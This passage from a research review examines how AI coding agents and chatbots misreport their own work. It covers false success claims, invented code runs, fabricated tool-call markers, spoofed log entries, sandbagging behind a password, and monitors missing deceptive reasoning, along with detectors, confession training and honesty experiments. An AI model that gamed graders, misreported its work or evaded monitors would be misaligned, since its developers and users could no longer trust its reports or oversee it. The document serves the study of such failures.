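| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count or test verdict | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations, such as an unproven cause | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |

These shares cover only errors that developers noticed, so they probably make overstated success look more common than it is. Developers notice a program that still crashes sooner than a wrong explanation of why it crashed. Fixing the problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and about 13 minutes of recorded model and tool time, though half of the cases took less than six minutes.

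### Real evidence cited for too much

In most of the admitted cases, the agent had actually edited files and run checks, and the log contained real results, but the agent drew a conclusion in its report that those results didn't support.

In one case, a plugin made the coding program OpenCode hang on startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it in isolation, using a mock client (a stand-in for the real program). The plugin initialised in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that OpenCode should now start normally. The developer tried it immediately, and OpenCode still hung.

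The plugin did start in 19 milliseconds when connected to the stand-in, as the log recorded. But the test did not use OpenCode's own services, so it could not detect a fault that arises only when the plugin interacts with them. Its miss rate for that kind of fault is 1, like that of casting out nines for swapped digits. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have been that the plugin initialised with a mock client in 19 milliseconds and that startup in OpenCode remained to be checked. The developer would still have learned of the progress, and would also have known what to try next.

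In another case, an agent pushed a fix for a live website or service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The log did contain a healthy result, but it was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). Later checks found that the old version was still running and the new one hadn't started, so the health check was accurate but hadn't tested the fix.

A developer could have caught this by comparing the label on the fix with the one in the health result. The mock-client error takes more knowledge to spot, because someone has to realise that a test of the plugin alone leaves out the part that matters. In both cases, a reader who finds a successful check in the log still has to ask what it was run on and under what conditions.

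An agent can also discard the relevant part of a tool's output. One agent ran Biome, a program that finds faults in code, and kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean". Later work turned up a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside a list of faults, so the output the agent kept, though genuine, proved only that Biome had finished.

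### An automated comparison

Comparing every claim with a long log by hand is slow. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report, compare them with the log, and quote the evidence for each verdict. Its instructions draw on the types of error found in the admitted cases. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

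They tested FaithDetector and the plain request on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. FaithDetector caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The plain request caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. On macro-F1, a score that combines both kinds of error and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims, FaithDetector scored 93.06 percent and the plain request 80.42 percent.

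FaithDetector raised false alarms on about 2 percent of faithful claims. A faithful claim was therefore about 7.5 times as likely as an unfaithful one to go unflagged, compared with 2.4 times for the plain request. The share of claims that were unfaithful fell from about one in five before the check to about one in thirty among those FaithDetector left unflagged.

Among other catches, FaithDetector flagged a report that said a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls, when the code had a "Load more" button. One of its false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The log showed that the file was missing before the command ran and that the command succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the report because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

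The results may make FaithDetector look somewhat better than it is. Its human annotators and its instructions came from the same research group, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations may share errors with the detector. The detector also needs the log. "Faithful" means only that the records support a claim, so a clean result doesn't rule out a fault that no check in the log could have found.

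### What a short report leaves out

Even an accurate report can leave out most of what an agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed all 5,851 sessions in the SWE-chat collection, which contain 355,942 tool calls. They matched each claim in an agent's final message to at most one action in the log. On average, the messages referred to 9.4 percent of the actions.

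Much of this is because final messages are short, as summaries should be. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical final message made four claims, so under the matching rule the message could refer to at most about 7 percent of the actions. But if a report doesn't mention a failed test or a deleted file, that is very weak evidence that neither occurred, since the report leaves out most of what happened.

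Reports also tended to follow the agent's plan when its actions had not. In 2,327 sessions with a stated plan, the further the actions strayed from the plan, the more the final message resembled the plan rather than the actions (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may come from how the two measures are calculated, since both depend on the log and use only six broad types of action, but adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report hardly changed the result. An agent that planned to edit, test and commit may therefore report doing all three even if it never ran the tests.

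Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also estimated how many claims the log supported. Simple rules, such as looking for a named file, settled 45 percent of the claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged nearly all the rest. Together they classed 35.3 percent of all claims as unsupported. The researchers then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and found that it accepted claims far too often. It had judged 67 percent of these claims supported, while the human coder accepted only 36 percent. The model accepted 37 claims that the coder rejected and rejected 7 that the coder accepted.

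In one claim the coder rejected, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the only commands in the log were text searches over the test files. In another, it reported opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but the log showed that it had only inspected earlier test runs.

Because the model was lenient, the two researchers treat 35.3 percent as a lower limit and base no conclusions on it. The hand-coded figure can't replace it, because the 99 claims came only from those the rules couldn't settle.

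Haiku's results differ from FaithDetector's, so neither supports a general conclusion about whether models can check reports. FaithDetector used a much stronger model, gave it the full record of the work and told it what kinds of error to look for, while Haiku received a claim and a list of candidate actions. Advani also found model judges poor at spotting false claims of success. Knowing that another AI has checked an agent's report is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows how often that checker misses a false claim.

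### Reports that admit failure

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the longer job of building or improving other agents to meet a customer's written requirements. They compared 61 of the final reports with the records of the work. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it, so a finished product's later failure on a hidden test didn't count against the report.

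| What the final report said | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| The work is complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work is partly complete or has failed | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, the chance that all nine were in completion claims would have been less than 2 percent. But the sample is small. Finding no contradictions in the other 21 reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent, and several reports came from the same models.

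Part of the asymmetry arises because a report that everything works is false if anything fails, while an agent that admits to unfinished work is claiming less. An admission can still be wrong, for instance by overstating how much works, but Wang and colleagues found no such case. It is reasonable to trust "I didn't finish this" more than "I finished this", at least when both come from the same agent.

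Several of the false completion claims resemble the case of the healthy server. In four of the six that came from building new agents, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Another report described improvements from the fourth round of work, but the delivered version came from the third round and lacked them. Checking either report against the log requires looking at the order of events as well as the events themselves.

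A completion claim that passes this audit may still be of little use to the customer, because an agent can truthfully report that its product passed the practice cases even if it fails on nearly all others. On the tasks that involved building a new agent, the 50 products scored an average of 11 out of 100 on hidden cases.

Admissions of incomplete checking can be useful as well as credible. In OverclaimBench's proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the folder with the most unread proofs. According to the log, it had opened all 74. It found two of the three planted defects, and its reader knew where to look for more. But the rest of a review can be unreliable even when the agent admits its gaps accurately. In another run, Claude Fable 5 accurately described which files it had only skimmed, but it did not report the disabled fraud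 alarm in a file it had read.

### Why the rates differ

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found much lower rates than these among coding agents that had to mark their work as verified or not. The mark counted as supported only if the agent had run a relevant check on the delivered code after its last change. In two versions of the set-up, the mark was unsupported in 22 and 32 of 510 runs. These figures are less certain than hand-coded ones because a single AI assistant reviewed the records and could see the overall results while reviewing them.

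| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a complete review | 36% of runs, 53% of incomplete runs |
| Advani | Success claims after failed customer-service tasks | 6% of conversations, 36% of failures |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37% of reports |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Claims without support in the log | At least 35% of claims |
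| Wang and colleagues | Completion claims that the record contradicts | 15% of reports, 23% of completion claims |
| *Knowing When to Stop* | "Verified" without a relevant final check | 4% and 6% of runs |

Much of the spread in the rates of false claims comes from what each study divides by. An agent can falsely claim success only if it has failed. The customer-service agents failed in 18 percent of conversations, while OverclaimBench's agents left their reviews incomplete in 68 percent of runs. The two studies' rates are much closer as shares of failed conversations or incomplete runs than as shares of all conversations or runs.

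Researchers set the difficulty of a controlled task and often choose tasks that bring out the behaviour they want to study, but they know exactly what the agent should have done and can check the same claim in every run. Field samples contain whatever developers asked for, including many small jobs that an agent can finish and describe correctly. Each report in a field sample also contains several claims, so it has more chances to include an error, and some of those errors will be minor, such as a miscounted list.

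The results also depend on the standard of proof. Yang and colleagues found that about a fifth of claims were unfaithful, while Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, using the same collection of sessions, found that at least a third were unsupported. Yang and colleagues didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because a test was missing, whereas Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a claim as unsupported if they found no action that supported it.

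Field samples also have gaps. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters who worked on public projects and chose to share their logs. Sessions they abandoned may have left no log, so the collection may contain too few failures, and a false claim of success is possible only when a session fails. Yang and colleagues therefore present their 37 percent as describing the reports they sampled, not the whole collection.

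## Cases and disclosures from developers and outside testers

A chatbot with no tools can't run code, so any claim that it did is false, and showing this doesn't require a log. In 2025 outside testers collected many such claims from an OpenAI model. Developers now measure how often their models misreport what they did, and have tried to train them to disclose what they haven't done.

### o3 and its laptop

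In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), the research lab Transluce described its tests of o3, a reasoning model, shortly before OpenAI released it. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have done this on its own laptop. In one conversation, a tester asked for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and described a program it claimed to have used to test it, but the number was not prime. When the tester pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

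Some of the conversations were with people at Transluce. To produce more, the lab had another AI model talk to o3 and try to draw out false claims about its actions, then used AI tools to sort the transcripts. o3 couldn't run code and all 71 claims were false, which establishes that the behaviour exists but not how common it is. The other model was trying to elicit it, and ordinary users may rarely ask the kinds of question that produce it. Users of the released model posted similar stories, including one in which o3, searching for somewhere to get oatmeal, claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds. These stories don't provide a rate either, because people post them for being striking.

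When testers asked o3 about its supposed runs, it invented more details. A question such as "What computer did you use?" assumes that there was a run. The false claim is also part of the text the model is continuing, and a plausible detail fits that text better than a retraction does. A person who makes up a story may contradict it after forgetting part of it, but a model can still read its earlier answers. If a model describes invented runs as readily as real ones, the extra detail is almost no evidence that a run took place (its likelihood ratio is about 1). It's more useful to ask for something testable, such as the number itself.

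Some coding agents in the SWE-chat collection admitted their claims were false when developers challenged them. This may have been easier because the results of their tool calls were still in the conversation.

### Why a model reports work it has not done

Training may reward false claims of checking. If a grader prefers solutions that look tested but can't see whether the tests ran, "I ran the tests" earns the same reward whether or not it is true, and skipping the tests takes less work. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog add that models sometimes learn to write answers that only look good to the grader, because good answers can be hard to produce.

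Transluce also suggested that o3 may lack the information it needs to answer truthfully. The model doesn't have access to its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asks how it found a prime, the number is still in the conversation but the reasoning that led to it is gone. This explains the invented details better than it explains the original claim, which o3 may make while its reasoning is still available.

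Rewards don't easily explain every case. One user objected that o3 had claimed to need a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. No user would be more pleased to hear that it took a weekend, so it is hard to see what the model would gain by saying so. A person given the same task could have truthfully said the same thing, and the model may have continued the text as a human expert would, including details that don't apply to a machine.

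A model can also pick up a pattern from the conversation it is in. In TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, the founder of an AI development platform, describes a coding tool that summarized the earlier parts of long sessions. In these sessions, the model began to report actions it had not taken. For example, it said it had closed an issue (an entry in a project's list of problems) when it had made no tool call and the issue was still open. In fresh sessions, it called the tools correctly.

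The developers suspected that the model was confusing actions it had taken with actions it had only described. They added a text marker to each summarised turn that listed the tools the model had called. After many of these markers had appeared in its input, the model began to write them itself without calling any tools. The software then included the false markers in the summaries, where they looked the same as true ones and gave the model more examples to copy.

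Long sessions differ from fresh ones in several ways, and a model working from summaries may have lost the record of what it did, much as o3 lost its reasoning. The copied markers are better evidence of imitation, because losing that record wouldn't lead a model to write them. But Cavale doesn't name the tool or say how often this happened, so his account is a single unverified case.

JetBrains' *When Tool Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025) describes a similar problem. After more than a hundred messages full of tool calls, a model kept calling tools when asked for a summary. The developers fixed this by pasting the whole history into a single message as quoted material, so it no longer looked like a conversation to continue. The pattern led to too many tool calls here, whereas in Cavale's case it led to claims without any tool calls.

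### Records that an agent can write to

Cavale's solution was to keep the record of tool calls outside the model's text. He argues that a model can learn to reproduce any safeguard written in a form it can generate, but that it can't fake a tool call with text alone, because the system records calls through a separate channel.

That is nearly right, but Ronacher points out that tool calls are also text, set off by special markers. The harness's log should be the only record the model can't write to. In Cavale's case, the marker looked like part of the log but was stored in the model's text, so its presence didn't prove anything.

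An agent that can write to the log itself is a more serious problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found spoofed tool calls, all on a small scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated from a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents, so a log is evidence only if the agent cannot write to it.

### Training on impossible tasks

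OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished. OpenAI counts both as deception, which it defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or what it did. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, and it covers more than false claims to have checked an answer.

OpenAI tried to reduce deception in gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as no network access. In others, the researchers disabled the model's tools, made them return errors, or removed something essential from the request, such as the image a question was about.

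They then compared the model with o3 on four tests:

| Test | What the figure measures | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench (unanswerable questions) | Questions it correctly declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

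These are large improvements, but the first three tests closely resemble the training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a benchmark by other researchers. The model may have learned to recognise missing images and broken tools without its honesty improving as much elsewhere.

The coding figures imply that a success claim has a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 for o3 and 6 for gpt-5-thinking, assuming that every deceptive response is a false claim of success and that the model always claims success when it finishes a task. These ratios would apply only where the failures resemble those in the test.

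OpenAI also used an AI monitor that reads reasoning traces to examine a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of conversations, 81 percent of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive ones. If deception is rarer in real use than in that separate set, a smaller share of the monitor's flags there may be correct. The 2.1 percent is a share of all responses, including many with no task to report on, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for coding agents' reports.

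The definition of deception can change the measured rate more than the choice of model does. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from the outside tester Apollo Research, reports a stricter definition for one test built around an impossible coding task. The rate of covert actions fell from 57 to 2.1 percent.

OpenAI was still running its deception tests when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and by then it had added to them two behaviours it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A calculator call in the log therefore does not always mean that the model had something to calculate.

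### Overclaiming in GPT-5.6

OpenAI now estimates how often a new model will misbehave by taking past conversations with real users, removing the last response and having the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that this solves the problem of unrepresentative tests if the sample is large enough and the software can detect the misbehaviour. The conversations also give a model few clues that it is being tested.

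OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol, using ChatGPT conversations that had originally involved GPT-5.5. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5 did in a matching simulation, and it concealed uncertainty 10 percent less often. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's real conversations, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel out some of this error. But OpenAI tested several behaviours with a lenient threshold for statistical significance and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the apparent changes could be due to chance.

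OpenAI ran a separate simulation of agentic coding, using its own staff's sessions. It rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and gives overclaiming success as an example of low severity. The published comparison focuses on level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though the rate remained low. The comparison gives little idea of how often Sol overclaimed, but OverclaimBench found that Sol and smaller related models still did so after incomplete reviews.

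In one case OpenAI reported, Sol edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that its script assigned the known target value directly and that the integral it cited never produced the result. OpenAI's monitor concluded that the model knew it had not done the work. Rerunning the script would only have reproduced the target value, so a reader would have had to look at the code to see that the value was assigned rather than computed.

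The card also gives a reason for caution about the 30 percent improvement. In both simulations, OpenAI judges misbehaviour from the model's reasoning trace. In separate tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, a monitor that saw only the trace caught fewer of Sol's misleading answers than of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its trace that it would answer as though it had made the changes. In the cases the monitor missed, Sol detected that its tools weren't working but treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to disclose the problem. Its final answer could then present unverified work as complete. Some of the apparent improvement in ChatGPT could come from traces that reveal less about the answer that follows.

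After testing Sol, METR (2026) said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models could have learned to evade detection. It pointed to incidents OpenAI had reported in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

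There is some evidence that Sol can't easily disguise its reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their traces, such as avoiding certain words. Sol succeeded in only 1.3 percent of traces about 5,000 tokens long, though that is about three times GPT-5.5's rate of 0.4 percent. But a monitor can miss a false claim even when the model isn't deliberately hiding anything, as the tests with broken tools show.

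### A separate report rewarded for honesty

A model rewarded for correctness, style and honesty all at once may give up some honesty for a better score on the other two. To avoid this, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) proposes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in it reduces the reward for the main answer.

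According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user as usual, and a system message then asks it for a report on that answer. The model has to list the explicit and implicit requirements for its answer, assess whether the answer met each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores only this report. If the user had asked the model to run a test, running it would be one of the requirements, so the model would have to state whether it had done so.

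The OpenAI researchers Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar, quoted by Willison (2026), compare confession training to an anonymous tip line on which a model can report itself, earning a reward for the report while keeping what it gained from the misbehaviour. Suppose a model has fooled a grader by claiming to have run a test it never ran. If it repeats the claim in its confession, it risks losing the reward for honesty and gains nothing, since its reward for the answer is already safe.

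This works only if the reward model can usually distinguish an honest confession from a false one. The researchers hypothesize that models will exploit this reward less than the ordinary one. DeepSeekMath-V2 also rewarded a model for admitting flaws in its proofs, and its method likewise depended on how well the verifier found those flaws.

Winsome Marketing, summarising OpenAI's results, reports that the model misbehaved without confessing only 4.4 percent of the time, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. As worded, this appears to be a share of all the tests rather than of the cases where the model misbehaved. If so, a model that misbehaved in 20 percent of the tests would have concealed 22 percent of its misbehaviour. To judge how far to trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour, a reader would also need to know how often the model confesses to things it didn't do.

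A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, so confessions are better suited to claims about the model's own conduct, such as whether it ran the tests or opened the file. The method doesn't directly discourage false claims in the main answer, because the model keeps any reward those claims earned. It is useful because it helps developers, and users who can see the confession, identify which answers to distrust.

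### Anthropic's experiments on honesty

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether general training in honesty carries over to situations the training didn't cover. They defined a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and used five settings in which versions of Claude often lied. In one, they had trained a model to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers when the user seemed to want the information for a harmful purpose, although it answered the same questions correctly when asked neutrally.

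The researchers ruled out training on examples from these settings because a developer usually can't label a model's lies in advance. The most effective training used unrelated conversations in which the user encouraged deception and the model answered honestly. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent.

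The starting rate of 27 percent comes from settings chosen because the models lied in them, so it does not measure Claude's behaviour in general. In the setting with harmful questions, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered wrongly, so its honesty rate started at zero and could not fall. Even with the best combination, about a third of the answers were still dishonest.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. When they asked a model to judge its own statements, it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful statement 82 percent of the time. Using a model trained for honesty as the judge raised this to 88 percent. More complicated methods, including some that used the model's internal activity, did worse than simple prompting and training.

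This result is better than those of many experiments in which models judged whether their answers were right. One possible reason is that a model that lies already has the information to recognise the falsehood, whereas a model that has made a mistake may not. But admissions can be unreliable. In a third setting, the researchers trained a model to do badly on mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. In simulated continuations of these conversations, the model said its solution was wrong for 77 percent of wrong solutions, but also for 40 percent of right ones. An admission therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of the solution being wrong, and standing by the solution had a ratio of about 2.6 in favour of it being right.

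The researchers didn't test a claim to have checked something in any of the five settings. The denial of encrypted instructions comes closest, since it is a false statement about the model's own conduct. They ran most tests with reasoning turned off, on models that are now old. The results give reason to expect that training can make such statements more truthful, but they don't show how truthful a current model's "I checked" is.

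## Experiments on readers who are shown the working

Anyone who redoes the additions in the model's written multiplication of 347 by 286 will find the error, but a reader who only skims the steps may become more confident in the wrong answer, 99,142, than someone who saw the answer alone. Whether shown working helps depends on what readers do with it, and researchers have tested this on people and on models acting as judges.

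### Confidence and accuracy

Shown working is useful if it makes readers better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose readers who see only the answers accept 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. They are twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. With the working, they accept 95 percent of the right ones and 75 percent of the wrong ones. They now trust the model more, but the ratio has fallen to about 1.3, so their acceptance is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

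In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The questions were hard exam questions and trivia, and the models are now old. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one about 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probabilities the models themselves computed were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time.

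In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest version was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54 percent for long explanations and 57 percent for the bare sentence). "I am sure" also produced more confidence than "I am somewhat sure", even though the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right. A bare "I checked" may well have a similar effect, though they didn't test one.

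People's judgements improved when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's computed probability. But the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, probably because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so the experiment mainly shows how people react to working they can't check.

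*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers if readers noticed them. Clickable sources, unlike longer explanations, give readers something to check that the model didn't write. They had the best effect, raising reliance on right answers and lowering it on wrong ones.

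### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, define error verifiability as how well the working lets a reader judge whether an answer is right. To measure it, they have raters judge each answer twice, once from the question and answer alone and once with the working. The first verdict shows how hard the answer is to judge without help. The score is

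verifiability = (R₁ + R₂ + W₁ + W₂) / 4,

where each term is the share of verdicts that are correct once raters see the working. R₁ covers right answers that raters accepted from the answer alone, and R₂ covers right answers that they rejected. W₁ and W₂ do the same for wrong answers. A rater who approves everything scores 0.5, because R₁ and R₂ are 1 while W₁ and W₂ are 0, even if the model is right 90 percent of the time.

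Three inexpensive models did most of the rating. To test whether they could stand in for people, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge solutions to 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight with the working and eight without. The models agreed with the students moderately well when both saw the working. The students' verdicts were correct 84 percent of the time without the working and 81 percent with it, a difference of about four verdicts out of 152. The working didn't visibly help them, perhaps because they could already judge most of the answers themselves. They also had only a few minutes per problem and weren't allowed scratch paper, which makes it harder to check steps.

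Across seven models, those with more accurate answers tended to have less verifiable working. The table gives results for five of them on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH500).

| Model | GSM8K, answers right | GSM8K, verifiability | MATH500, answers right | MATH500, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75% | 0.760 | 33% | 0.765 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 78% | 0.804 | 47% | 0.764 |
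| Grok-4 | 93% | 0.627 | 79% | 0.765 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 0.640 | 90% | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |

The more accurate models lost most of their points on wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on GSM8K, raters who saw its working caught only 7 percent of the errors they had missed when they saw only the answer, and 26 percent of the errors they had caught that way. For OLMo2-7B, the figures were 47 and 72 percent.

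The trend has exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick on MATH500, and the scores of the strongest models are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 got so few MATH500 answers wrong that half of its score depends on a handful of the 200 problems, some of which may have mistakes in the answer key. The raters reasoned step by step when they saw only the answer but gave an immediate verdict when they saw the working. The researchers chose this combination because it matched the students best, but part of the drop may come from less thinking rather than from persuasive working. The results still suggest that a quick read of a strong model's solution will expose few of its errors.

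Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the working of three small models without changing the answers. Numbered steps, more formal prose and shorter text all lowered verifiability on GSM8K and had small, mixed effects on MATH500. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain helped little, and no more than doing so for every answer.

Two other methods did help, and both added information. For mathematics, a model compared the working with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out doubtful steps, which raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08. This didn't work consistently for factual questions. For those, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim, and a smaller model added a note beside any that Sonnet had found false or couldn't verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. In both cases the rater learns the outcome of another check, so the benefit depends on how good that check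 is.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people are likely to approve and so can reward convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. They had 35 experienced readers judge answers to questions about a long passage, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write their own tests.

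| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted approval of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one programming example, the trained model's code passed every test its evaluator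 wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's code passed 58 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its evaluator wrote.

The programming result is less surprising given the reward used in training. The researchers rewarded code for passing two easy tests because evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three simple ones. This may be a fair imitation of a hurried reviewer, but it directly favours code that handles simple cases. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

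Wen and colleagues' models are old, and their evaluators had little time. Zhu and colleagues more recently tested two open models at successive stages of training. When raters had accepted a wrong GSM8K answer from Tulu 3.1-8B without seeing the working, seeing it led them to reject the answer 72 percent of the time before the model was trained on preferences and 60 percent afterwards. On MMLU, a general exam, the figures were 29 and 30 percent. The drop on GSM8K is a hint that training on preferences can make errors harder to spot, but the effect isn't consistent, and the raters were models, not people.

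### When the working makes a check easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Fok and Weld think so many experiments on explanations have had disappointing results because most tasks don't allow easy verification, however the model explains itself. Whether the explanation faithfully records the model's reasoning matters less on this view.

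Working saves the reader effort only when checking it is easier than redoing the task. Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't check the explanations, and Zhu and colleagues' students could often judge the answer without them, so neither group had much to gain from the explanations. Working should help most when readers can follow an argument they would have struggled to find. This is true of a mathematician reading a clear proof, and of anyone checking a proposed solution to a logical formula clause by clause.

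Zhu and colleagues describe two experiments that found gains from easier explanations. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong predictions when explanations were less demanding, and in 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that a more readable format helped people detect errors. Zhu and colleagues' own format changes didn't reliably help, but their raters were models. A person who has to hold several steps in mind may benefit more from a clear layout than a model does.

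Developers can also train a model to write working that is easy to check. In prover-verifier games, which Kirchner and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, one model, the prover, learns to write reasoning that another, the verifier, can check. Zhu and colleagues report that the working also becomes more legible to human readers. The training lowers accuracy somewhat, a loss that Kim and Lee call a "legibility tax" in the title of a 2026 paper. The method addresses a weakness of rewarding only right answers, which is that a model can earn the reward with working nobody else can follow. A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if readers then catch more of the remaining errors.

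### People checking an agent's actions

An agent's log gives a reader far more to look through than the working for a sum. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants using the existing display, which showed the agent's steps and summaries, missed small errors that had large effects on the result. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

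Saving time is a benefit, but the added confidence is a risk if people then stop checking sooner. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review. A display that makes each spot check quicker won't help people find errors in the parts nobody looks at.

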